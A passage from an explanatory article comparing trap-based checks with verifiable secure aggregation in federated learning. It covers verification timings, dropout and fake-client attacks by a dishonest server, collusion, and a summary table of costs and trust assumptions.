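| MobileNet-V1 | 517.39 s | 0.67 s | 772 times |
| ResNet-18 | 1,934.16 s | 1.03 s | 1,878 times |

They ran the experiments on one RTX 3090 graphics card and measured only verification, leaving out training, ordinary aggregation and the encryption that both methods need. A second cryptographic scheme was slower still on the two smaller networks, and they couldn't complete it on ResNet-18 with their equipment.

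The speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. If Bottoni and colleagues' times grow in proportion to model size, their tags would take about 31 seconds for ResNet-18, and EIFL's verification would take about 13 seconds. The trigger would then be about 30 times faster than the tags and about 13 times faster than EIFL's verification, instead of almost 1,900 times faster. These are rough estimates, because the three groups used different hardware.

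The difference matters even less if the federation already uses secure aggregation. With 20 clients and masking that takes about 3 minutes per round, EIFL's verification would add only around 7% to the total time.

### Certainty in each round

The boosted trigger is also a weaker test than a cryptographic proof, because only one client checks each round. With a proof, every client can check every round, and a wrong sum for the listed clients will almost certainly fail the check. Unusual data can't cause a false alarm, because the check tests only the arithmetic, not how the model behaves.

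A failed proof also gives other people better evidence than a trap alarm does. In Bottoni and colleagues' scheme, anyone with the public keys can repeat the check. The server should sign what it returns, as with a trap.

A server can still omit a client and pass the check by listing the client as a dropout. A client that sent an update will detect that its name is missing, but it can't prove whether the server omitted it deliberately or the connection failed. A signed receipt for each update would help settle this.

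### Fake and dishonest clients

Neither a trap nor a proof of aggregation shows that the other clients are real. Suppose the server secretly runs 19 of the 20 clients. The masks cancel and the tags are valid, but the server knows the 19 fake updates and can subtract them from the sum to recover the real client's update.

A trap can sometimes detect fake clients. If the real client has 1,000 examples and each fake client claims only one, the real client's share of a weighted average is 98%. A fingerprint would reveal that large share, while the proof would still pass. But if the fake clients claim normal amounts of data and send ordinary-looking updates, the trap won't detect them either.

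Bonawitz and colleagues use a public registry of keys to stop a server from inventing clients. This works only if someone other than the server checks who registers. A group of hospitals can do that when they sign their contract, but phone users usually have to trust the company that runs the server.

Real clients may also collude with the server. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) splits the work between two servers that must not collude with each other. Verification still fails if a server colludes with some of the clients, because those clients can submit forged results as their own updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) allows for malicious clients and for servers that drop updates, but needs at least one honest server.

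An honest server can also correctly add up poisoned updates. Korneev and Ramon describe zero-knowledge proofs that let a client show, without revealing its data, that it did the agreed calculation. These proofs can expose a client that skips or changes the calculation, but they don't show that the client's data is genuine.

A federation of known institutions should therefore use secure and verifiable aggregation if its server supports it. If the server's operator refuses to use it, a client can still set a trap.

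| | Ordinary trap | Boosted trigger | Secure aggregation | Secure and verifiable aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | The client has far too large a share | The server omits updates | The server reads updates or averages a small group | The server also returns a wrong sum |
| Cost | Some extra computation, possible harm to the model | About 1 second on ResNet-18, plus secure aggregation | Masking time, up to about twice the data sent | Masking, plus roughly 1 to 3 seconds per million weights |
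| Trust needed | The client's own software | A secret schedule and an anonymous verifier | Real clients, enough of them honest | Real clients that don't help the server, and in some schemes an honest setup |
| Server's cooperation | None | It must run secure aggregation | It must run the protocol | It must also handle the tags or check values |
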